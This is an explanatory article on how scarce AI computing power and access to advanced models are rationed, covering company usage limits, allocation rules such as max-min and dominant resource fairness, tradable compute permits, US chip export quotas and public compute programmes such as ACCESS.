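# Rationing computing power and access to advanced AI models: allocation rules, staged release and accountability

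## What is scarce, and why it is rationed

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Model access is permission to use a model, and it ranges from using a chat window to holding the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Neither is available to everyone who wants it, so an allocator has to decide who gets some, how much, and who waits. The allocator may be a government agency, a committee of scientists, a company or the operator of a market. Rationing means dividing the supply by a deliberate rule.

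People still run out of AI computing power, even though the supply is large. By the end of 2025, the five biggest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, and Nvidia's chips made up about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

### Rival scarcity and imposed scarcity

Economists call a good rival when one person's use of it leaves less for others. An hour on a chip is rival because if a biology laboratory has the chip from noon to one o'clock, nobody else can use it then. Chips are also easy to count and withhold, which is why Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, consider compute more practical to govern than data, algorithms or models.

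A model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and two laboratories can hold the same weights without either losing anything. Access to a model is scarce either because there are too few chips to run it for everyone who asks, or because its owner has decided to hold it back. The second kind is imposed scarcity. The best-known case dates from April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software, only to selected organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing. More data centres would relieve a shortage of chips, but they would not help a firm that Anthropic had left off the list, because Anthropic did not exclude it to make room for another firm.

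Running a model is rival too, though less neatly than a chip-hour. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips serving Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each request in the example has 8,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) and 1,000 tokens of output. The rack handles requests in batches, and before any correction for real-world losses a batch of B requests takes about

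max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B) milliseconds.

The rack takes about 0.87 seconds to process one request alone, and it spends most of that time reading the model's weights out of memory. Requests in a batch share this reading time, so 869 requests together take only 1.3 seconds, and up to that point an extra user slows the others very little. Beyond that point the processors are full, and doubling the batch to 1,738 requests doubles the time to 2.6 seconds. With 25,000 tokens of input, about the average for an AI agent writing software, the rack fills up at only 130 requests.

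The heaviest users take up computing power that could serve a much larger number of other people, because chips produce far less output when requests are long. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia Blackwell chips in existence at the end of 2025 could together have produced about 20 billion output tokens a second on short requests, but only 500 million on requests with 128,000 tokens of input.

### How a shortage of chips becomes a usage limit

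Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, explained in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that a heavy user of office software costs the provider little more than a light user, while a customer who uses an AI model ten times as heavily costs roughly ten times as much. A company that charges a flat $20 a month must therefore cap use or steer easy questions to a smaller, cheaper model. It also cannot simply keep plenty of chips in reserve. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know what demand will be, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much.

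Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth and had seen something more like eightyfold, according to a quotation in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. The shortfall had already affected customers. In late March the company announced that subscribers on its Free, Pro and Max plans would use up their five-hour allowances faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, though their weekly totals would stay the same. Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude's Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits* reproduces the notice, in which Anthropic estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. Some of the heaviest users reported exhausting their five-hour allowance in 20 minutes.

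Anthropic also favoured some uses over others. It stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from using flat-rate subscriptions. Boris Cherny, who runs its coding product Claude Code, wrote that the company was prioritising customers of its own products and its API, the channel through which other software calls the model. These measures did not make the service reliable. *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, an April Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, put the API's uptime at 98.95% over the previous 90 days. Business software firms commonly promise 99.99%. One software company's founder moved its agent product to OpenAI's model because of the outages.

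On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. The same day it doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code for paying plans and dropped the peak-hours reduction for Pro and Max. When a company can lift a limit once chips arrive, without reconsidering who deserves access, that is good evidence of rival scarcity.

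Other companies made similar choices. OpenAI closed its video generator Sora partly to free chips for coding and business products. Constantin (2026), in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, relays a Financial Times report that Google capped the use of its Gemini models by Meta, a rival and a very large customer, and that Meta then told its staff to conserve tokens. CoreWeave, which rents out chips, raised prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. In November 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced a daily cap, cut the length of a single input to about 40,000 characters and stopped reviving conversations that had been idle for a week. CNews' *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей* (2026) connects these limits to a jump in use, including an 801% rise in traffic to one DeepSeek model on the model marketplace OpenRouter in one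 week of October.

Customers also compete with the company's own researchers for computing power. Heim cites reports that about 60% of AI companies' compute goes to research and development, leaving a minority for serving users. So a company setting a usage limit is partly deciding how many chips to use for its next model, a decision subscribers don't see.

### How fast the supply is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to an estimate Epoch AI published in October 2026. Epoch AI put growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. Capacity for running agents has risen faster. It grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute, according to an 18 November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The index used to measure this capacity also accounts for memory and communication between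 chips.

Demand is harder to measure than supply. In May Epoch AI compared supply, which was growing 3.4-fold a year, with several rough indicators of demand, which were growing about tenfold, and concluded that a crunch was near if it had not already begun. The tenfold figure is somewhat doubtful because it rests largely on counts of tokens that companies processed. A company can only process as many tokens as its chips allow, so much of the rise must reflect smaller and more efficient models. Epoch AI says it does not know the average size of the models that processed the tokens.

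By late 2026 there were signs of slack. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, in The Information, cites brokers who said some start-ups were quietly trying to pass on capacity they had rented. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter of 30 November, reported that Anthropic had handed chips back and that SpaceX had cut its rents for Blackwell chips by more than a quarter. Yet according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*, the chipmaker AMD was still describing demand as ahead of supply, and DeepSeek was turning users away in the same month. Slack and shortage can coexist because firms commit to capacity far in advance, on forecasts that turn out too high or too low, and one company's idle servers don't help another company's customers until somebody arranges a deal. Compute in December 2026 looks scarce in some places and at some times,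 but the evidence is probably too mixed to call it a general shortage.

### Why not leave it to price?

The usual way to divide a scarce good is to let its price rise until buyers want no more than sellers have. The rental market for chips works this way. The price of an hour on a Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 within two months in early 2026, which allocated chips without anyone having to review applications and gave owners a reason to install more. Heim expects AI companies to rely on price eventually, but says they prefer limits for now so that everybody gets some use of the product. The companies are also competing for users and could easily lose them by raising prices.

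The case for allocating compute by something other than price starts with buyers' unequal budgets. A bid reflects both how much a buyer wants something and how much money the buyer has, and an auction cannot separate the two. Even Anthropic, which had committed some $895 billion to compute and related contracts by the end of September, warns in its prospectus that it competes for chips with companies that have "significantly greater financial resources", as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. A university department has even less to bid with, and Heim and colleagues name academics, start-ups and poorer countries as groups to which a government might direct compute.

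Much of the benefit of public research goes to people who never pay for it, so a researcher's budget understates what the work is worth to everyone else. This is a large part of the argument for public compute, which Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, define as schemes that use government money to give particular groups access to computing resources. Most existing schemes mainly serve researchers. Davies and Vipra also warn that a government that hands out vouchers for commercial cloud services may simply subsidise the dominant firms.

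Charging for access doesn't solve the safety problem, because someone who wants a model to break into hospital networks may be able to pay for it, and the harm falls on strangers. Fines and lawsuits after the event deal with most such harms, but Heim and colleagues think control in advance is justified where the damage would be too great for anyone to compensate for afterwards.

Governments apply similar reasoning to rival states. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced rules that require licences before overseas data centres supply large amounts of compute on advanced American chips to companies from countries of national-security concern. These companies could pay, and the data centres were willing to serve them. Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ*, which relays Reuters, reports that the rules could delay the next flagship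 model of the Chinese developer Z.AI until 2027.

Each departure from allocation by price requires someone to judge merit or danger, which price does not. Heim and colleagues favour some public steering of compute but warn that companies may capture the regulator and that officials may abuse their power. These risks are the main argument for allocating by price, even where budgets are very unequal.

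### Leicht's forecast

In May 2026 the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Cut Off* that three pressures together would soon end open access to the most advanced models.

One reason for restricting access is security. Developers will hold back models that help attackers, and they will also limit access to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. If a rival can copy a model's abilities within six months, the developer has only that long to earn back the cost of making it. A second reason is limited compute. Each new customer of an advanced model uses chips that could serve an existing one, so willingness to pay counts for much less than it did with ordinary software. Leicht also expects the US government to gain a formal say over releases for security reasons, and later to use it as leverage in trade and other disputes. The result is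 a queue. American security agencies see a new model first, then trusted companies that defend important systems, then firms that have passed background checks. Everyone else gets a chatbot or a coding tool with limits, and gets full use only after the next generation has entered the queue. Leicht welcomes none of this and proposes more data centres, better defences, and deals in which other countries offer cheap energy in return for guaranteed access.

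The best reason to doubt the forecast is that advanced capabilities become widely available anyway. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Developers publish the weights of such models for anyone to download, and no allocator can recall them. Falling prices also weaken Leicht's case. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data showing that the price of AI text processing fell 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026. It also reports that OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July and that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

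Leicht anticipated this objection. He wrote that efficiency makes last year's abilities cheap but not this year's best model, and that people in competition with each other need the best. Whether this answer is enough depends on how much harm a half-year delay does. It would barely affect a firm that wants its invoices sorted, but it could be disastrous for a hospital defending its network against someone with the newest model. The delay could also grow. According to the Reuters account, Moonshot expects the gap between its large models to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign data centres entirely. Of Leicht's three pressures, government involvement has held up best since May, and the claim about compute has held up worst, at least for customers who can manage with the second-best model.

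### Four questions for any regime

An allocator has to settle the same four questions whatever its reason for rationing, and whether it uses an auction, a quota or a waiting list. Anthropic's March 2026 limits are an example of a company settling them almost without saying so.

Who may apply? Anyone could use the free plan or take out a subscription, though not through every outside tool.

A subscriber's plan set their allowance, and the time of day changed how quickly it ran out. Subscribers who could move work to the evening lost little.

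Anthropic said it was investing in efficiency and would keep users posted, but it gave no date or condition for widening access. The limits rose when the SpaceX deal came through.

Cherny replied to complaints about the decision on X, and dissatisfied customers could switch to OpenAI, which had promised to double its own limits. That may be enough accountability for a coding subscription. It is much less adequate when a government decides who gets access, or when only one company has the model and applicants have no alternative.

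## Rules for dividing a limited supply

An allocation rule turns applications, bids or claims into shares of a supply or places on a list. The simplest rule gives everyone the same amount. Proportional cuts shrink every request by the same percentage, which favours whoever asked for the most. Under merit review, experts score proposals, which favours good projects but also skilled proposal writers. A rule based on need favours applicants who would be worst off without help. A queue favours people who hear early and apply fast. A lottery does not favour any applicant over another. An auction favours people who both want the supply badly and can pay for it. A tradable credit scheme gives out credits for free, often in equal amounts, and lets holders sell the ones they do not want. A quota caps how much a person, firm or country may have, without guaranteeing that anyone will get that much.

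Some applicants learn what a rule rewards and fake it. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a 2011 conference talk by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gives two examples from shared data centres. One cloud provider set separate quotas for two kinds of task. Users noticed that the first quota was low and rewrote those tasks to run in the slots meant for the second kind. A search company offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for instance 80% of the time, and users wrote loops that only kept the processors running.

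### Three applicants for 100 units

Suppose an allocator has 100 units of compute, and three applicants can use 10, 30 and 80 units, for a total of 120. Equal shares would give each applicant 33.3 units. The first two could not use all of theirs, so 26.7 units would sit idle while the third applicant was 46.7 units short.

Proportional cuts avoid the waste. Each applicant gets 100/120 of its request, or 8.3, 25 and 66.7 units. But if the third applicant claims 160 instead of 80, the requests total 200 and everyone gets half. The third then receives the 80 it wanted, and the honest applicants fall to 5 and 15. They will probably exaggerate too next time, and the allocator will no longer learn anything from the requests.

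Max-min fairness makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. If three applicants request 10, 30 and 80 units from a supply of 100, the allocator raises all three shares together until the first applicant has its 10 units, then raises the other two until the second has its 30. The third gets the rest, for a total of 60. It would also get 60 if it claimed 160 or a million, and claiming less than 60 would only reduce its share. Ghodsi and colleagues say that users have no reason to lie, and that each is guaranteed the smaller of an equal share and its full request. The allocator can still openly favour some users by giving them larger weights. If two users with weights of 1 and 2 both want the whole supply, they get one third and two thirds of it.

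This protection depends on the allocator knowing who counts as one applicant. If two laboratories both want all 100 units, each gets 50. If one of them registers as two applicants, it gets 66.7.

Max-min fairness also does not account for how the compute will be used. Suppose each unit produces a public benefit of 1 if the first applicant uses it, 5 if the second does and 3 if the third does. Total benefit is greatest when the applicants receive 0, 30 and 70 units respectively. The table compares the rules, counting only the units that applicants can use.

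| Rule | First | Second | Third | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly equal shares | 10 | 30 | 33.3 | 260 |
| Proportional cuts, honest claims | 8.3 | 25 | 66.7 | 333 |
| Proportional cuts, third claims 160 | 5 | 15 | 80 | 320 |
| Lottery for the order of service (average) | 6.7 | 21.7 | 71.7 | 330 |
| Max-min fairness | 10 | 30 | 60 | 340 |
| Greatest benefit | 0 | 30 | 70 | 360 |

In the lottery, the allocator draws an order at random and serves each applicant in full until the supply runs out. Actual allocations vary a lot around the averages, and in two of the six possible orders the first-listed applicant gets nothing. A queue works the same way, except that arrival times set the order.

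Giving the first applicant its 10 units reduces total benefit by 20. Whether that is too much depends on how well the allocator knows the benefits. Applicants will overstate their own, so an allocator that wants the division in the last row of the table needs either reviewers or prices. If a review panel mistakenly ranks the third applicant above the second, the division becomes 0, 20 and 80, and the total benefit is 340, the same as max-min fairness achieves without a panel. Review also takes time and money, so some funders draw lots among near-equal proposals. The case for merit review, which public programmes such as America's NAIRR and Europe's EuroHPC use for large awards, is therefore strongest where projects differ greatly in worth and experts can identify the better ones.

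An auction would produce the same allocation of 0, 30 and 70 units if every bid matched the public benefit. At a price of 3 per unit, the first applicant buys nothing, the second buys 30 units and the third buys the remaining 70. Tradable credits handed out in equal shares lead to the same allocation, but buyers pay other applicants rather than the auctioneer. The first applicant sells its 33.3 credits at 3 each and receives 100, whereas it would receive nothing in the auction. Neither method solves the problem of unequal budgets, though free credits give a poor applicant something to sell.

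### Why medicine combines principles

Doctors have been dividing limited supplies for much longer than AI companies have, and with more at stake. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) examine eight principles for allocating goods such as organs and vaccines. Lotteries and queues both aim to treat people equally. Two more principles favour the worst-off, either the sickest or the youngest. Two maximise total benefit, counted in lives saved or in years of life. The last two reward social usefulness. Instrumental value gives people priority for what they will do for others, and reciprocity repays what they have already done. The three bioethicists leave out ability to pay because they do not regard it as a plausible way to divide life-saving treatment.

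Their argument depends on a distinction between insufficient and flawed principles. An insufficient principle leaves out something that matters. A lottery is insufficient because it gives the same chance to someone who would gain 40 years of life and someone who would gain four months, but it can still form part of a good system. A flawed principle lets something affect the allocation that should not matter at all, and adding other principles does not remove it. First come, first served also ignores differences between patients, but it is flawed in practice because people with money, information and free time reach the front of the queue.

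Persad and colleagues also reject treating the sickest first, a rule many people find obvious. The rule does not account for how much a patient will benefit, or for a healthier patient with a worsening disease who may later be worse off. It also gives hospitals an incentive to temporarily alter or misrepresent their patients' condition, as some American transplant centres did to obtain organs.

None of the remaining principles is sufficient by itself. Saving the most lives does not settle whether to save one 20-year-old who could live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who could live another ten each. Judging people by their instrumental value requires another goal, such as saving lives, to define who is useful. In the 1960s a committee in Seattle used social worth to allocate dialysis machines and favoured parents and churchgoers. Persad and colleagues therefore combine five principles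 in what they call the complete lives system. It gives priority to younger people who have not yet had a full life, though adolescents come before infants, and it considers prognosis and the number of lives saved. It uses lotteries to choose between roughly equal patients and considers instrumental value only in public health emergencies.

Combining principles does not guarantee a good result. The American points systems for organs combined prognosis with waiting time and sickness, two principles that Persad and colleagues reject. They also let well-off patients join several waiting lists at once. Critics of the complete lives system say it discriminates against the old. Its defenders reply that everyone passes through every age, so priority for the young treats people equally over a lifetime. A harder problem is that the system assigns no weights to its principles. Persad and colleagues,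 who proposed it, call it a framework and not an algorithm, and two hospitals could follow it faithfully and choose different patients.

Much of this reasoning, but not all, applies to compute. A heart can't be divided, so treating people equally can only mean giving them equal chances of receiving one. An allocator can divide chip-hours into equal amounts, but a place in an early-access scheme for a restricted model is more like a heart. Giving such a model first to organisations that maintain software for everyone else is allocation by instrumental value. It invites the abuse that Persad and colleagues warn about, because whoever chooses the favoured occupations can choose those of their friends. The objection to putting urgent cases first is weaker for compute. Part of the case against treating the sickest first is that livers stay scarce, so saving one patient now means refusing another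 later. The supply of chips grows several-fold in a few years, so an allocator that serves an urgent project today has a better chance of serving a less urgent one next year.

A combined rule can also be simple. In the example with 100 units, the allocator could guarantee everyone 5 units and give out the rest by expected benefit. The applicants would get 5, 30 and 65 units, for a total benefit of 350, halfway between the total under max-min fairness and the maximum possible total. How high to set the guarantee is a judgement about fairness.

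### Sharing chips and storage together

Computing jobs need several resources at once. One job may use few accelerators (specialised chips) and a lot of storage, and another the reverse, so it is not obvious what an equal share would be.

Equalising the sum of each user's percentage shares of processors and memory can leave a user with less than an even split of the cluster would. Ghodsi and colleagues give the example of a cluster with 70 processors and 70 gigabytes of memory. The first user's tasks each need 2 processors and 2 gigabytes, and the second user's tasks each need 1 processor and 2 gigabytes. If the scheduler equalises the sums, the first user gets 30 processors and 30 gigabytes, which is about 43% of each instead of half.

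Dominant resource fairness (DRF) solves this problem by applying max-min fairness to users' dominant shares. A user's dominant share is the largest fraction that its jobs take of any one resource's total supply, and that resource is the user's dominant resource.

Take a centre with 900 accelerators and 1,800 terabytes (TB) of storage. Each of user A's jobs needs 1 accelerator and 4 TB, or 1/900 of the accelerators and 1/450 of the storage, so storage is A's dominant resource. Each of B's jobs needs 3 accelerators and 1 TB, or 1/300 and 1/1,800, so B's dominant resource is accelerators. If A runs a jobs and B runs b, DRF finds the largest numbers that satisfy

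a/450 = b/300 (equal dominant shares)

a + 3b ≤ 900 (accelerators)

4a + b ≤ 1,800 (storage).

The first line gives a = 1.5b. Substituting this into the second gives 4.5b ≤ 900, so b can be at most 200; the storage limit alone would allow 257. A therefore runs 300 jobs with 300 accelerators and 1,200 TB, and B runs 200 jobs with 600 accelerators and 200 TB. Each holds two thirds of its dominant resource. Neither can use the remaining 400 TB because no accelerators are left. A real scheduler starts a job for the user with the smallest dominant share whenever there is room, so it doesn't need to solve any equations.

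*Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) describes the four properties that make DRF attractive, and the example satisfies all of them.

- Sharing incentives: every user does at least as well as with an equal split of everything. Half the centre would let A run 225 jobs and B 150.
- Envy-freeness: no user would prefer another's allocation. With B's bundle A could run only 50 jobs, and with A's bundle B could run only 100.
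- Pareto optimality: nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Any extra job needs an accelerator, and A and B are using all 900.
- Strategy-proofness: no user can gain by misreporting its needs. If B pretends that each job takes 6 accelerators, it still ends up with 600 of them, but with only 100 TB of storage, and the number of jobs it can really run falls from 200 to 100.

A market lacks the last property, because a user can gain by misreporting its needs. If A and B each start with half of everything and trade at competitive prices, A ends with about 409 jobs and B with 164. Together they use the whole centre and finish more jobs, 573 against 500. But if B claims to need 2 TB per job instead of 1, it gets enough for 180 jobs. Ghodsi and colleagues found the same weakness in a version of this case one hundredth the size. DRF removes the incentive to misreport but lowers output, and the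 loss can be large. Parkes and colleagues show that with m resources DRF may achieve only about 1/m of the greatest possible total welfare. They also prove that any rule with sharing incentives, envy-freeness or strategy-proofness has the same problem.

The proof of strategy-proofness assumes that each user needs resources in fixed proportions, which is not true of a laboratory that can save storage by recomputing its data. The proof also assumes that half a job is worth half as much as a whole one. This is roughly true of a thousand small simulations, but false of a training run that needs 512 chips at once and gets nothing from 256. Parkes and colleagues prove that when jobs are indivisible, no strategy-proof rule can be Pareto optimal and also offer sharing incentives. Nor can a strategy-proof rule combine Pareto optimality with a relaxed form of envy-freeness. The replacement they designed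 is Pareto optimal, offers sharing incentives and satisfies the relaxed form of envy-freeness, but it is not strategy-proof.

DRF in its basic form also treats the centre as one pool, though some jobs will run only on particular machines, and it assumes that nobody registers twice. More fundamentally, it treats every job as equally worth running. That suits colleagues who share a cluster, but an agency choosing between a cancer study and a chatbot for ordering pizza would first have to judge how much weight each deserves.

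### Tradable permits for the largest training runs

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 World Economic Forum article by Christoph, proposes rationing compute for the most advanced models the way the European Union rations carbon emissions. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on the amount of compute and other signs of capability, and cap the total compute for such runs in each period. Developers would get permits, measured in units of compute, at auction or from each other. Random audits and rising penalties are meant to make cheating cost more than compliance. The auction revenue could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that have none.

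The number of permits a developer needs also depends on risk. Independent evaluators assign each developer a multiplier, which is lower for those with strong safeguards. If two companies each plan a run of 100 units of compute, with multipliers of 0.8 and 1.5, the first needs 80 permits and the second needs 150, so safety work saves money. But a cap on permits doesn't fix the total amount of compute. A thousand permits would allow 1,250 units if every developer had a multiplier of 0.8, and only 667 if every developer had 1.5. The regulator would have to choose between capping compute and capping estimated risk.

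Christoph's evidence is the European carbon market, which began in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. Some of that fall is surely due to cheaper wind and solar power and to other policies. The history still shows that a regulator can repair a badly calibrated market if it has years to do so.

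Market power is a greater danger for compute than for carbon, because there would be so few traders. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that frontier governance can concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. He counts this as an advantage, which it is for inspectors, but in an auction it lets a large buyer move the price. If the three applicants in the earlier example all pay the highest failed bid, the third can lower the price by asking for less. When it asks for all 80 units at 3 each, 10 of those units fail and the price is 3. When it asks for only 70, the highest failed bid is the first applicant's 1, so the third gets the same 70 units for 70 instead of 210. A rich laboratory might also buy permits it does not need in order to stop a rival from training. The regulator could limit holdings or let unused permits expire, but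 each restriction would prevent some of the trades that are supposed to move permits to their best use.

The other main objection concerns measurement. Cloud companies already meter and bill chip-hours, as Christoph points out, but he concedes that compute is not the same as harm and that developers might split their work into pieces below the threshold. Belfield explains that governments use compute as a proxy anyway because they often learn what a model can do only after its training, when it may be too late. He adds that better algorithms and training spread over many sites would weaken the proxy. As algorithms improve, the same number of permits allows a more capable model, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady. The risk multiplier would also require evaluators to make the subjective judgements about models that Christoph hoped to avoid by counting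 compute.

A regulator could get some of the benefits of a permit market without creating one. Belfield suggests making access to large concentrations of chips conditional on accepting oversight, so that a company that refuses inspection cannot get enough chips for a frontier run. This avoids auctions and permit hoarding, but it does not push developers to save compute. Christoph gives no figures for the market's cap, threshold or multipliers, so it is hard to say whether a market with perhaps eight participants would be worth the trouble.

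### Country quotas: the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed advanced AI chips by country across most of the world. It sorted the world into three tiers. The law firm Perkins Coie lists the United States and 18 partners in the first tier, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The third tier contained Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran. Every other country was in the second tier.

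First-tier countries could buy freely, while officials would presume denial of sales to third-tier countries. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that for each second-tier country, officials would presume approval until exports to it for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of combined chip power, and would presume denial after that. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, equates this ceiling to 49,901 Nvidia H100 chips, worth roughly $1.25 billion.

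India had the same ceiling as Yemen under this equal-shares rule applied to countries. The rule had the same weakness as strictly equal shares in the worked example, because one country's unused allowance did not pass to another. The ceiling also did not guarantee anyone chips, since buyers still had to find a seller.

There were several exceptions to the national ceiling. A customer could buy up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, and these did not count towards the national total. According to LexBlog, a country's ceiling could double if its government made security commitments. The largest exception was for approved companies, called "national validated end users". Their limit was about 100,000 H100-equivalents in late 2025, rising to 270,000 a year later and 320,000 the year after that. These limits applied to each company in each country, according to a table in *Computational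 Resource Control* from MP-IDSA, an Indian defence institute. Such chips did not count against the host country's allocation, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls. One approved company could therefore have installed more than six times the basic national ceiling, so approval would have mattered much more than the quota to a country with large ambitions.

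According to CSIS, approval required a review by four federal departments and compliance with strict requirements on cybersecurity, staff and Chinese suppliers. Companies from first-tier countries could seek a universal authorisation covering many countries, but American firms that used it had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and at least three quarters in first-tier countries. They could put no more than 7% in any single second-tier country.

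The quotas were meant to reduce chip smuggling to China. China was obtaining restricted chips through other countries, and American inspectors could not watch every warehouse. If fewer spare chips circulated abroad, smugglers would have fewer to divert. The rule also aimed to keep second-tier countries about a generation behind in training advanced models.

Critics thought the rule would drive customers away. Brookings, another Washington think tank, published an argument that it would significantly undermine American leadership in AI. CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most, as its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027. The rule also put Poland and the Baltic states in the second tier, although they were close military allies. CSIS warned that the rule encouraged countries to turn to open models, including Chinese ones, because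 its controls on model weights did not apply to published weights.

Another complaint was that the quota would shrink as chips improved. By CSIS's figures, the 50,000 H100s are equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,000 of its GB300s. This is slightly misleading, because the smaller number of chips does the same amount of computing. However, the country's computing power would have shrunk relative to that of competitors without a ceiling, which is what matters to anyone hoping to train a leading model.

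The quotas were never applied, because in May 2025, as most of the requirements were about to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The announcement did not repeal the regulation. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. When reports in 2026 suggested that the department might revive the old approach, it refused, calling the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Tom's Hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

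### What governs chip exports now

The November rule replaced the worldwide quota with licences that depend on the chips' destination, user and purpose. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that exporters already needed a licence for about 40 countries, and for companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country wherever they operated. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, but chips for American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for pre-approved organisations.

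The largest change is to the rules on renting chips. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), they could apparently rent time on them legally in other countries, and Southeast Asian data centres grew to meet the demand. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from embargoed countries or Macau. At the conversion rate used for the old quotas, that is only about 760 H100s.

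Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that networked sites working as a single pool count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its chips among several buildings. If the data centre won't say who its customers are, officials will presume that the exporter knew. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

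Officials will review the applications for these data centres case by case. Other licence conditions, which the bureau codified in January 2026, already required some exporters to vet their customers' customers and obtain outside tests of the chips, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) invited American companies to form consortia and sell complete AI systems abroad, so the department now both promotes and restricts exports.

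A quota of 49,901 chips was crude, but a government could plan around it. Case-by-case review lets officials distinguish a hospital from a front company, but a buyer in Malaysia has no number to plan with. It is also less clear than before which past rentals of computing power were legal. The bureau maintains that its older controls already covered some of them, and Holland & Knight reports that it is advising companies that read those controls more narrowly to disclose their own violations.

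## Public compute programmes: small awards first, large ones after review

Public compute programmes give researchers time on supercomputers, or the means to buy it elsewhere, without making them bid for it. Reviewing every request thoroughly would often cost more than the request is worth, but without any review the machines would go to whoever asked for the most. Many programmes therefore use graduated allocation, in which newcomers get a small award after a light check and a larger one after they show that they need it and have used the first with some competence.

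A small award is partly a test of how many computing hours the full project will take. An applicant who has never run the software on a given machine can only guess, and reviewers can't do much better. After some trial runs, both can base their estimates on measurements. A small award also means the programme loses little if the project fails.

### One project's path through ACCESS

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds ACCESS, a programme that shares out time on 55 computing and storage systems. Suppose a soil scientist at a small state university, who has never used a supercomputer, wants to train a model that estimates soil moisture from satellite images.

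She qualifies because ACCESS accepts US-based researchers in any field, from graduate students upwards, if they belong to a recognised organisation and use its email address. To apply for Explore, the smallest of the four project types, she submits a short summary of the work and a CV. Staff check that she is eligible and that the machines suit the work, but no panel scores her proposal. Decisions typically take up to two weeks, though ACCESS (2026) reported in a January presentation that most approvals took under 24 hours.

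The Explore limit is 400,000 credits, according to ACCESS's *Project Types*. A credit is worth about an hour on one processor core or a gigabyte of storage, and an hour on a graphics chip (GPU) takes more than one. The scientist gets half her credits at once and the other half after a progress report of at most three pages. She exchanges them for time on a particular machine at a fixed rate. The centre running the machine may change or decline the exchange if the work doesn't suit the machine or the machine is too busy, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. Unlike the tradable credits described earlier, hers cannot be transferred to anyone else's project.

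If she runs out, she can apply for Discover, which has a limit of 1.5 million credits and requires a one-page proposal. The ACCESS rules set the first instalment after an upgrade at half the new limit minus what the project has already used, so she would get 750,000 − 400,000 = 350,000 credits. But under this formula, a project that has used all 1.5 million Discover credits and moves to Accelerate, where the limit is 3 million, would get nothing. The wording could also mean half of what remains under the new limit, which would give that project 750,000 credits.

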